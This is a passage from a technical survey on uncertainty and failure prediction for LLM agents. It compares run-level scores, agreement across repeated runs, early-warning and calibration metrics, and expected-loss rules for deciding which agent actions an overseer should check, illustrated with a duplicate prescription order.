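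Oh and colleagues describe a run as an exchange between an agent and its environment. It starts with a task E_0 and a user's request O_0. At turn i the agent takes an action A_i and gets back an observation O_i, such as a reply from the user or the output of a tool. The state E_i holds the conversation so far and the contents of any databases, which the agent can see only through its tools. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty U, the total for a run F of T turns is

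$$U(F) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\,\bigr]$$

The three terms cover the request, the agent's actions and the responses it gets. Most methods estimate only the uncertainty in the actions. The responses are hard to include because they come from people and tools, not from the agent's model. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

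A deeper problem is that extra steps can never lower a run's total, because no term in the sum can be negative. Yet an agent that asks a question or looks something up is often more likely to succeed. Suppose a patient who takes two blood pressure medicines writes "renew my blood pressure pills". One agent picks a medicine at random and orders it, so its action has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Another agent always asks which one she means, and she is equally likely to name either. Its question has zero entropy, her reply has 0.69 nats, and the order that follows has zero. Both totals are 0.69, but the first agent orders the wrong medicine half the time and the second almost never does.

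Leaving out the observations fixes this example but not the general problem, which is that high uncertainty at a step can reflect either ignorance or several valid ways to proceed. An agent may be uncertain whether to ask the patient or check her record, for instance, when either would be fine. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem and call for methods that detect when an action reduces uncertainty.

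The pilot study tested simple averages on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests from a simulated user. Token scores and verbal confidence, averaged over each run, were poor predictors of whether GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 succeeded, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

### Summaries of step scores

The cheapest run-level scores take the agent's confidence at each turn, s_i, and summarise it:

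$$g_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i, \qquad g_{\min} = \min_i s_i, \qquad g_{\text{last}} = s_T$$

The mean score works best if failures come from uncertainty across many steps. The minimum works best if one weak step ruins a run, and the last score works best if the agent's final action reflects everything that went wrong earlier.

Suppose the four steps of the prescription renewal have confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. The mean is 0.95, the minimum is 0.90 and the last step's confidence is 0.98. If the agent then sends the same order again, also with a confidence of 0.98, the mean rises to 0.96 and the other two stay the same. The run with the duplicate order therefore looks at least as safe as the correct run on all three summaries.

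### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to doubt at steps where the agent seems to be off course. With U_i for the uncertainty of step i and W_i for its weight, the score for a run of N steps is

$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_i U_i)^2}$$

U_i comes from the average log-probability of the tokens in the step's reasoning and action. The simplest weight is the sum of two distances, one between the question and the run so far, and one between the step's action and the resulting observation. The main version infers from these distances whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course, using a hidden Markov model, which is a statistical model of states that can't be observed directly. People must label example runs to train this model.

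The weights can help a lot. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the trained version had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81 with three models, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the same formula without weights. But with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the weights made almost no difference (0.778 with them and 0.782 without). Zhao and colleagues tested only question answering, where the tools search for information but don't change anything.

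Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. For a task x and a decision y_t at step t,

$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{new}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t;\, y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing an earlier decision reduces uncertainty about this one. Suppose the patient's record contains conflicting doses. The agent writes 10 mg in its summary 70% of the time and 40 mg the other 30%, and then always orders the dose it wrote. Across all possible runs, the order has an entropy of 0.61 nats, all of it inherited from the summary. Once the summary is written, the order has zero entropy, so a score on the order alone would not reflect any of this uncertainty.

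Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible run. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, carries out one of them, and measures how far the others are from it. The more they differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. On question answering and operating system tasks, this raised AUROC by 2.3–11% over the best single-answer methods combined with simple summaries.

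Two of its assumptions are doubtful for prescriptions. The first is that the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions, which rules out an occasional time-out. The second is that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. If the distance measure treats "10 mg" and "40 mg" as nearly the same text, the inherited uncertainty will look small.

### Repetition, mismatch and links between steps

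Agents can fail while their token probabilities stay high, for example by going round in circles. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore look for several warning signs at each step and keep only the largest:

$$r_t = \max\{\,U_t,\; \alpha D_{\text{rep}}(t),\; \beta D_{\text{tool}}(t),\; \gamma D_{\text{user}}(t)\,\}$$

U_t is surprise, the average negative log-probability of the content words. D_rep is high when the agent's message closely resembles one of its recent messages in both wording and meaning. D_tool and D_user measure mismatch, either between a tool call and its result or between the agent's message and the user's reply. The weights α, β and γ put the signs on a common scale. The score for the run then combines the average of its K riskiest steps with the single riskiest:

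$$\text{TRACER} = (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{(i)} + w\,r_{(1)}$$

where r_(1) is the largest step risk, r_(2) the next largest, and so on.

On τ²-bench, TRACER had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 across three models and three types of task. It beat token entropy, stated confidence, semantic entropy and SAUP in all nine combinations. The evidence for using the maximum of the warning signs is weaker, because adding them together came within 0.03 of it in eight of the nine. The surprise term also ignores tokens that are pure numbers, which is a serious gap for medical use because doubt about whether a dose is 10 or 40 would not affect it.

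Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, compare steps more systematically. Their method, RUPA, draws a graph of the run in which a step can have seven kinds of link. It can link to the step before it, the latest message from the user or environment, a similar earlier action, a step that it extends, an alternative line of reasoning, an error message, or the original goal. Uncertainty then passes along the links:

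$$G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}\,(P_i + Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it} + \epsilon}$$

P_i is the uncertainty stored at earlier step i, Q_it measures drift from the goal, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight w_it depends on the type and strength of the link and decreases over time. RUPA adds G_t and a running average of past uncertainty to the step's own uncertainty. In the renewal example, the second order could link to both the first order and the time-out message and inherit uncertainty from both.

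The table gives AUROCs from RUPA's tests for three open models, averaged over τ²-bench, a set of command-line tasks and a set of general research questions.

| Score | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.566 | 0.596 | 0.712 |
| UProp | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.721 |
| SAUP | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.761 |
| TRACER | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.743 |
| RUPA | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.780 |

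RUPA scored highest for each model, but only 0.05 to 0.09 above plain sequence probability. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of method.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach ignores what happens inside a run and checks whether the agent does the same thing again. GraphACM compared the actions of repeated runs that had reached the same state. A simpler score is the share of k runs that give the most common final answer:

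$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

where n_a is the number of runs that end with answer a.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The agents could search, retrieve a document or give an answer. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82–87% of its answers were right, compared with 41–65% when they followed four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions cause both more varied runs and more errors. After a correction for difficulty, the relationship remained for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

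Disagreement between runs is more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing a better answer. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three agreed raised it from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the models, but left 38–46% of questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%. The runs were consistent but wrong on 5.5–10% of questions, depending on the model. Comparing runs misses these consistent errors, as does comparing repeated answers.

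Three runs also reveal little about any one task. Mehta gives a bound on how far the observed agreement may be from the agreement over unlimited runs:

$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

With three runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.78, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 185 runs. Filtering by agreement can still improve average accuracy over many tasks, but three matching runs are weak evidence about one patient's prescription.

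A consistency score also depends on which parts of the runs are compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated tasks in which agents call tools with real consequences. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for the tools used and their order, but only 0.69 for the arguments. When the tool sequences were stable, 90% of runs succeeded, compared with 61% when they were not. Variation in arguments had no significant relationship with success, and the paper calls it benign. That may be true for search terms but not for doses, and an average over all arguments doesn't show which of them varied.

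### A comparison on the same runs

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) provide the broadest comparison of these approaches. They tested gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 on four sets of tasks: 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, and the airline (50 tasks), telecom (114) and retail (114) parts of τ²-bench. For each task they recorded a main run, whose success the scores had to predict, and three more runs with random sampling.

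For self-assessment, the model read the task's rules and the transcript up to its last action, then judged whether it had succeeded. One version scored the run by the probability the model assigned to the word "True", and another by the probability the model wrote out.

They measured agreement in several ways. One compares the sets of action types in the main run, S, and in each of the m repeated runs, S_j:

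$$\text{agreement on the set} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|}$$

Another score is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of action types into the other's. For a third, a separate language model reads two transcripts and judges whether they reached the same outcome, but not whether that outcome was right. Bouchard and Chauhan checked these judgments against the database contents for 1,365 pairs of runs and found a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93.

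The table takes the best score from each family for each combination of model and task set. It gives the average of these AUROCs and the highest one.

| Family | Extra computation per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 1 model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on final messages | 3 runs | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on actions | 3 runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
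| Judged agreement on outcomes | 3 runs and 3 model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Agreement on actions has the highest average, but it beats self-assessment by only 0.014, and there were four agreement scores to choose from compared with two for self-assessment. These averages do not justify three extra runs per task when one model call gives nearly the same result.

The AUROC of token scores depended heavily on how the scores were summarised across a run. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that failed runs usually had higher confidence than successful ones. No fixed rule for summarising the scores solved this problem. With gpt-4o-mini, the minimum length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Of 240 token-score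 results, 91 were below 0.5, though only 21 had 95% intervals entirely below it.

Versions of SAUP adapted to these runs did no better, averaging at most 0.43 on τ²-bench. They did not reproduce SAUP faithfully, because the transcripts lacked separate reasoning text and labels marking when the agent was off course.

Self-assessment was the strongest method that needed little compute in most settings, but it too failed in some. The probability of "True" had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Mehta found stated confidence almost useless, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, though the two studies used different tasks and prompts. Bouchard and Chauhan gave the model the task's rules and told it to count partial completion as failure, which may have made its judgments more useful.

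Agreement had its largest advantage on airline tasks. The next table compares the best self-assessment and agreement scores for each model, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column ranks runs only by how few tool calls they made.

| Model | Self-assessment | Agreement | Fewest tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.55 (0.40–0.71) | 0.65 (0.46–0.81) | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.70 (0.55–0.83) | 0.82 (0.69–0.93) | 0.77 |
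| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 (0.24–0.56) | 0.58 (0.38–0.76) | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 (0.29–0.58) | 0.87 (0.73–0.98) | 0.69 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.66 (0.44–0.87) | 0.74 (0.59–0.88) | 0.76 |

Agreement beat self-assessment for every model, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for Qwen3.5-9B. Counting tool calls beat the best agreement score for three of the five models and needs no repeated runs. It doesn't always work, though. On retail tasks with MiniMax-M3, its AUROC was 0.38, which is worse than chance. Still, before using a more elaborate score, a developer should check that it beats a count of tool calls.

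The intervals are wide throughout the study, typically ±0.10 where a model had at least 20 successes and 20 failures on a set of tasks, and ±0.17 where it had fewer than 20 of either. Most rankings of individual scores are therefore unresolved. The broader finding that no family works everywhere is better supported because it is based on large reversals across many combinations.

Agreement between runs is a poor sign of success when an agent keeps failing in the same way. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded. With gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where only 11% of the main runs succeeded, judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance (0.5).

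### Repeating runs that have real effects

Three extra runs roughly quadruple the cost of a task, which can be affordable when the task is short. Mehta estimates that three runs of a HotpotQA question cost $0.03 to $0.15 in total. Those runs averaged four or five steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps on software engineering tasks.

Side effects are a more serious obstacle. Repeating the prescription renewal would send extra orders to a real pharmacy. It would also spoil the measurement, because on the second run the agent might find the first run's order in the database and behave differently. Mehta's analysis requires independent runs, and he notes that a shared database would break this condition.

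Each repeated run therefore needs its own copy of the environment. τ²-bench can provide one because its users are simulated and its databases can be reset. A hospital would need a test copy of the patient's record and a simulated pharmacy, and possibly a simulated patient to answer the agent's questions. With a simulated patient, the agreement score would partly measure how much the patient's answers vary. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge this problem in their tests, where each repeated run had a new conversation with the simulated user.

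Sampling the agent's next action several times, without executing the alternatives, takes less computation than repeating full runs. Bouchard and Chauhan took five samples at each of 647 points in gpt-4o-mini's airline runs. The best score had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.65 for full repeated runs. The test included only 12 successful runs, so it is unclear whether either score is better than chance. Sampling next actions is safe, but it can't reveal problems that appear only after an action takes effect.

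### The duplicate order

A score on either lisinopril order alone cannot detect the duplicate. The table shows how several run-level scores would respond to it, assuming the agent also ran three times in a simulator without the time-out and sent one order each time.

| Score for the real run | One order sent | Two orders sent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step confidence | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Lowest step confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
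| Agreement on the set of actions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agreement on the sequence of actions | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Judged agreement on the outcome | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A score can cover the whole run and still not reveal the duplicate order. Agreement on the set of actions doesn't count repeats, and the summaries of step confidence don't involve comparing the two orders. Judged agreement gives the clearest warning, but only because the simulated runs went differently. If the simulator had reproduced the time-out and the agent had sent the order twice every time, all three agreement scores would be 1.0.

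Even a clear warning would not show what to stop, because judged agreement would also be zero if the agent had ordered 40 mg once or ordered the wrong drug. The scores Bouchard and Chauhan tested require a completed run, and by then both orders would be at the pharmacy.

TRACER's repetition sign points to a specific step, because it would reach its maximum at the second order if the first was recent enough. But it would reach the same value if the first order had been lost and the patient needed the second. The agent can't tell a duplicate from a needed replacement until it asks the pharmacy whether the first order arrived.

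## When during a task a score predicts failure

A score on a whole run can be accurate but come too late to prevent harm. Suppose the renewal agent sends the lisinopril order at step 4, then messages the patient, books her next blood pressure check and closes the request at step 7. If its confidence drops only at step 7, the pharmacy already has the order. When a run produces only an answer, no harm occurs until someone relies on it, so a score at the last step is early enough.

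### Confidence in the middle of a research task

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well scores predict failure at each stage of a run. They tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on 200 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, with a search engine, a tool for reading web pages and a limit of 80 tool calls. It output a confidence from 0 to 100 with every call. For runs of at least 11 steps, they calculated AUROCs at each tenth of the run, using only the information available by that point.

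At the end of a run, the last stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, stated confidence and the four token scores each averaged 0.60 or less, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70. Using the lowest stated confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

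To see what this difference means in practice, suppose an alarm goes off whenever confidence is below 0.9. On average, about 62 of every 100 runs failed. Based on the reported precision and recall, the alarm would go off at the halfway point in about 93 of the 100 runs, including roughly 33 of the 38 that later succeeded. At the end, it would go off in about 54 runs, only 6 of which succeeded.

The halfway result may be weak partly because the main prompt was about how likely the next tool call was to return useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. A search can be well chosen even in a run that never finds the answer. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about reaching the correct final answer and saw the same pattern, but only with one model on two of the benchmarks.

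A second model's score may predict failure earlier than the agent's own confidence does. GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's score had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81.

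### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak halfway scores to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one of their examples, the question describes a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for both together, while its confidence fell from 70 to 55. The next step led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and the run ended with confidence at 95, so a monitor that stopped the run at 55 would have prevented the agent from succeeding.

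To find out how common this is, the researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches. These figures are probably too low, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that people had marked in 200 runs and almost never flagged a switch where there was none.

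Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Question difficulty doesn't explain the change. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after on hard questions, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

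The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has read more, and the analysis doesn't compare them with equally late steps in runs that never switched. The two alternative prompts also asked about the current line of search, so a model could correctly give a low number just before changing direction and succeeding. A live monitor couldn't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run ends.

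### Tasks where actions change the system

An agent can easily change direction after a web search, but a command may delete a file or alter a program, which limits what the agent can do next. Li and colleagues therefore expected confidence stated halfway through a task to be more informative on command-line tasks than on search tasks. They tested three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives AUROCs for stated confidence.

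| Model | Research tasks, halfway | Command-line tasks, halfway | Command-line tasks, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

Agents also switched direction less often, doing so in 50% of command-line runs and about twice per run on average. If the pattern holds more widely, early warnings would work best on the tasks where they are most needed.

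The evidence for that conclusion is weak because it comes from one benchmark and three models, two of them from the same family. Feedback is another possible explanation, since faulty commands often produce error messages, unlike web searches. A pharmacy order has lasting effects but may give no such feedback.

These AUROCs are also calculated across runs of different tasks, so a score can do well just by identifying the harder tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes one bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A score that assigns each attempt its bug's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it uses no information from the runs. Among attempts at the same bug, its AUROC is 0.5. Such a score can help a developer decide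 which tasks to give the agent, but not which runs to stop.

They then tested predictors on large collections of coding runs. In these collections, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs used to compute an ordinary AUROC involve different tasks or models. The table gives results for about 80,000 runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. The predictor used signs such as error messages, repetition and message length.

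| Turns observed | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

In another collection, with 67,000 runs, the AUROC within tasks stayed at about 0.50 through turn 20. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only when that AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

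Coding agents edit files, so lasting changes alone evidently don't make failure predictable early. The study didn't test stated confidence, so it doesn't contradict the TerminalBench figures. But those figures also compare runs of different tasks, so some of the advantage over research tasks may come from recognising hard tasks. Comparing repeated runs of each TerminalBench task would show how much.

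*Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes on agents' internal activations to predict failure. After one round of TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small models. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, one model's AUROC rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. An agent's activations can therefore contain information about failure early in a task, even when the agent doesn't express it. However, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early probes on software tasks were weak at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones on the same task.

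### Calibration at checkpoints

An overseer who wants to act on an agent's forecast of success needs it to be calibrated as well as good at ranking runs. Lin and colleagues propose a version of ECE for this purpose, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, such as every step, the agent forecasts whether the whole run will succeed. The metric sorts forecasts from all runs and checkpoints into bins and compares them with the final outcomes:

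$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|I_m|}{n}\,\left|\frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m}\bigl(Y_j - \hat{R}_{jt}\bigr)\right|$$

Here R̂_jt is the forecast at step t of run j, Y_j is 1 if that run succeeds and 0 if it fails, I_m is the set of checkpoints in bin m, and n is the total number of checkpoints. Computing the metric requires judging only finished runs, which is much easier than judging every step.

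Pooling all the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.6 chance of success at step 2 of each of 100 renewal runs, and 70 of them succeed. Fifty runs finish before step 8, all successfully. In the other 50, the agent forecasts 0.6 again at step 8, but only 20 succeed. Over the 150 checkpoints, the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.6, so TC-ECE is zero, even though the agent was underconfident by 0.1 at step 2 and overconfident by 0.2 at step 8. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the success rate, for each part of the run.

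They measured both on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and on the ALFWorld household games, with up to 50 steps per game. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
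| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four were much more overconfident late in the run than early, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early. Most of the runs still going near the end are therefore failing, and the agents don't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Recalibrating the forecasts without accounting for the step doesn't solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, it cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

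Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a model that used only the step number. On ALFWorld the step number ranked runs far better, with AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.768, compared with 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts and 0.293 for Llama's. Llama's forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs have similar lengths, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, and the difference for Qwen2.5-32B was too small to be sure of. The step-number model had an advantage because it was fitted to recorded outcomes, but recalibrating the agents' forecasts on the same kind of data did not fix their ranking on ALFWorld.

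A high step number may mostly indicate a hard task. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of ALFWorld task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Even so, stated confidence should predict failure better than simple baselines such as the step number and the count of tool calls.

These scores are also high at the first error, where most of the damage begins. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, few of which succeeded, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. Both models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the action they took at that step.

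### Reconsidering an action during the run

Some methods nevertheless intervene on stated confidence during a run and report clear gains. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, have the agent state a confidence and explain its doubts with every proposed action, and keep both in its memory for later steps. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the software doesn't execute the action. It returns the explanation to the agent, asks it to address those doubts and samples N new responses, normally three. It then chooses the action a with the highest score:

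$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

where a_k is the action in response k and c_k its stated confidence. Suppose the agent proposes 40 mg with a confidence of 0.7 because the record contains two doses. If two of the new responses choose 10 mg with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third chooses 40 mg with 0.9, then 10 mg wins by 0.57 to 0.30.

The table compares success rates on 140 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

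| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reconsider every action | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Start again after failure, up to three attempts | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Vote among six sampled actions at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reconsider when confidence is low | 74.3% | 42.9% |

On ALFWorld, about 20 runs that failed without the method succeeded with it, and about 5 that succeeded without it failed. In one of these new failures, the agent found a pen, began to doubt that it was a pen, and searched a drawer until it ran out of steps. Reconsidering often raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, because the agent convinced itself that a wrong plan was right.

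The confidence score's contribution is less clear. With the full history available, the agent succeeded most often at a threshold of 0.9, where it reconsidered 77% of its steps. At that threshold the score does little to narrow down which steps to reconsider, so much of the gain may come from the extra sampling and the written explanations.

### Interrupting a run or starting again

Li and colleagues compared this method with BrowseConf-Neg, which waits until the end of a run to check the agent's confidence. If confidence is below 0.9, BrowseConf-Neg starts a new run and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten runs in total. With two models on all three research benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy than reconsidering mid-run, for a similar number of steps.

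The two studies reach opposite rankings on different tasks, but in both, confidence was most informative at the last step. In the ALFWorld runs without intervention, Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 for confidence at the last step, 0.78 for the average over the run and 0.67 for the lowest value.

Their method can work without predicting whether a run will fail, because it only has to find actions worth a second look. A false alarm usually adds a few model calls, although it occasionally spoils a good run. An alarm that ends the run discards all the agent's work, so it must be correct much more often.

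In the direct comparison, Li and colleagues also used a different setup from the one Zhang and colleagues had used for research tasks. Li and colleagues checked confidence at every step and set the reconsideration threshold at 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues checked the research plan before any searches began and set the threshold at 0.95. Zhang and colleagues' setup raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a benchmark of research reports slightly, from 50.6 to 52.0, with the same model as judge. That benchmark rewards thorough reports, whereas BrowseComp rewards finding one correct answer. Restarting is probably the better default for research questions with a single answer, but the evidence doesn't extend to every kind of task.

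A prediction of failure can also be used to stop a run and restart the task. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on recorded coding runs to predict failure. They set its threshold so that it would stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped tasks from scratch raised the share of software issues solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The share rose to 71.8% when the new run could inspect the old run's edits and choose whether to apply them, so most of the benefit came from building on the first attempt.

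A coding agent can discard bad edits and return to a clean copy of the program, but the renewal agent can't withdraw an order by restarting. If the new run has no record of the first order, restarting will probably cause a duplicate. A safe restart would need a record of every action already taken.

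## Deciding when to stop or check an action

An overseer who receives an uncertainty score before an action takes effect still has to decide whether to stop or check the action. Checking every action is slow and expensive, but checking only the most uncertain ones ignores how much damage each could do.

### Expected loss

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p and would then cause a loss L. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. A check costs k and misses a share γ of errors, so the expected loss with a check is γpL, plus k. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost:

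$$(1-\gamma)\,p\,L > k \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\,L}$$

The second form gives each action its own uncertainty threshold, which falls as the possible loss grows.

Suppose the renewal agent books the patient's next blood pressure check and sends her order to the pharmacy. It gets the booking wrong 20% of the time, and rebooking is a loss of 1. It gets the order wrong only 2% of the time, but a wrong order is a loss of 1,000. A pharmacist's check catches 90% of errors and is itself a loss of 1.

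| Action | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Loss avoided by checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the appointment | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Send the order | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

A rule that flags every action with an uncertainty above 10% would flag the booking but not the order. Lowering the threshold to 1% would flag the order too, but the pharmacist would still waste time checking the booking. Any uncertainty threshold low enough to flag the order would also flag the booking.

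By the formula, the order is worth checking whenever its chance of error exceeds about 0.11%, or one in 900. Few uncertainty scores are accurate enough to show whether an order exceeds that threshold. If the true error rate were 0.1%, a thousand past orders would contain about one error, so a hospital would need many thousands of labelled orders to test the score. When the potential loss is this large, it is simpler to check every action. An uncertainty score is more useful when the potential loss is moderate, because the threshold then falls in a range where the score can separate risky actions from safe ones.

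In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rule in a simulation. Their system gives each tool a fixed severity, based on facts such as whether it can change data or transfer money, then adjusts it for the scale of the action to estimate the loss. This estimate plays the same role as a harm grade for a claim. They also point out that the expected losses of separate steps add up to the expected loss of the run, even if errors at different steps depend on each other. Probabilities of success are harder to combine. Each step's estimate must still be correct, so the chance of error for a second lisinopril order must account for the first.

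The simulation had 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated with 20 random seeds. Read-only actions made up 58% of the total, reversible changes 28%, and irreversible actions 14%. The software could verify an action, try a reversible one in a test environment, or send a high-stakes irreversible one to a person for approval. All the methods in the table used the same amount of computation, except the baseline without checks.

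| How the method chose what to check | Runs without an error | Runs with a serious error | Average harm per run | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 29.5% | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 48.8% | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Loss if wrong | 43.5% | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Expected loss | 46.3% | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
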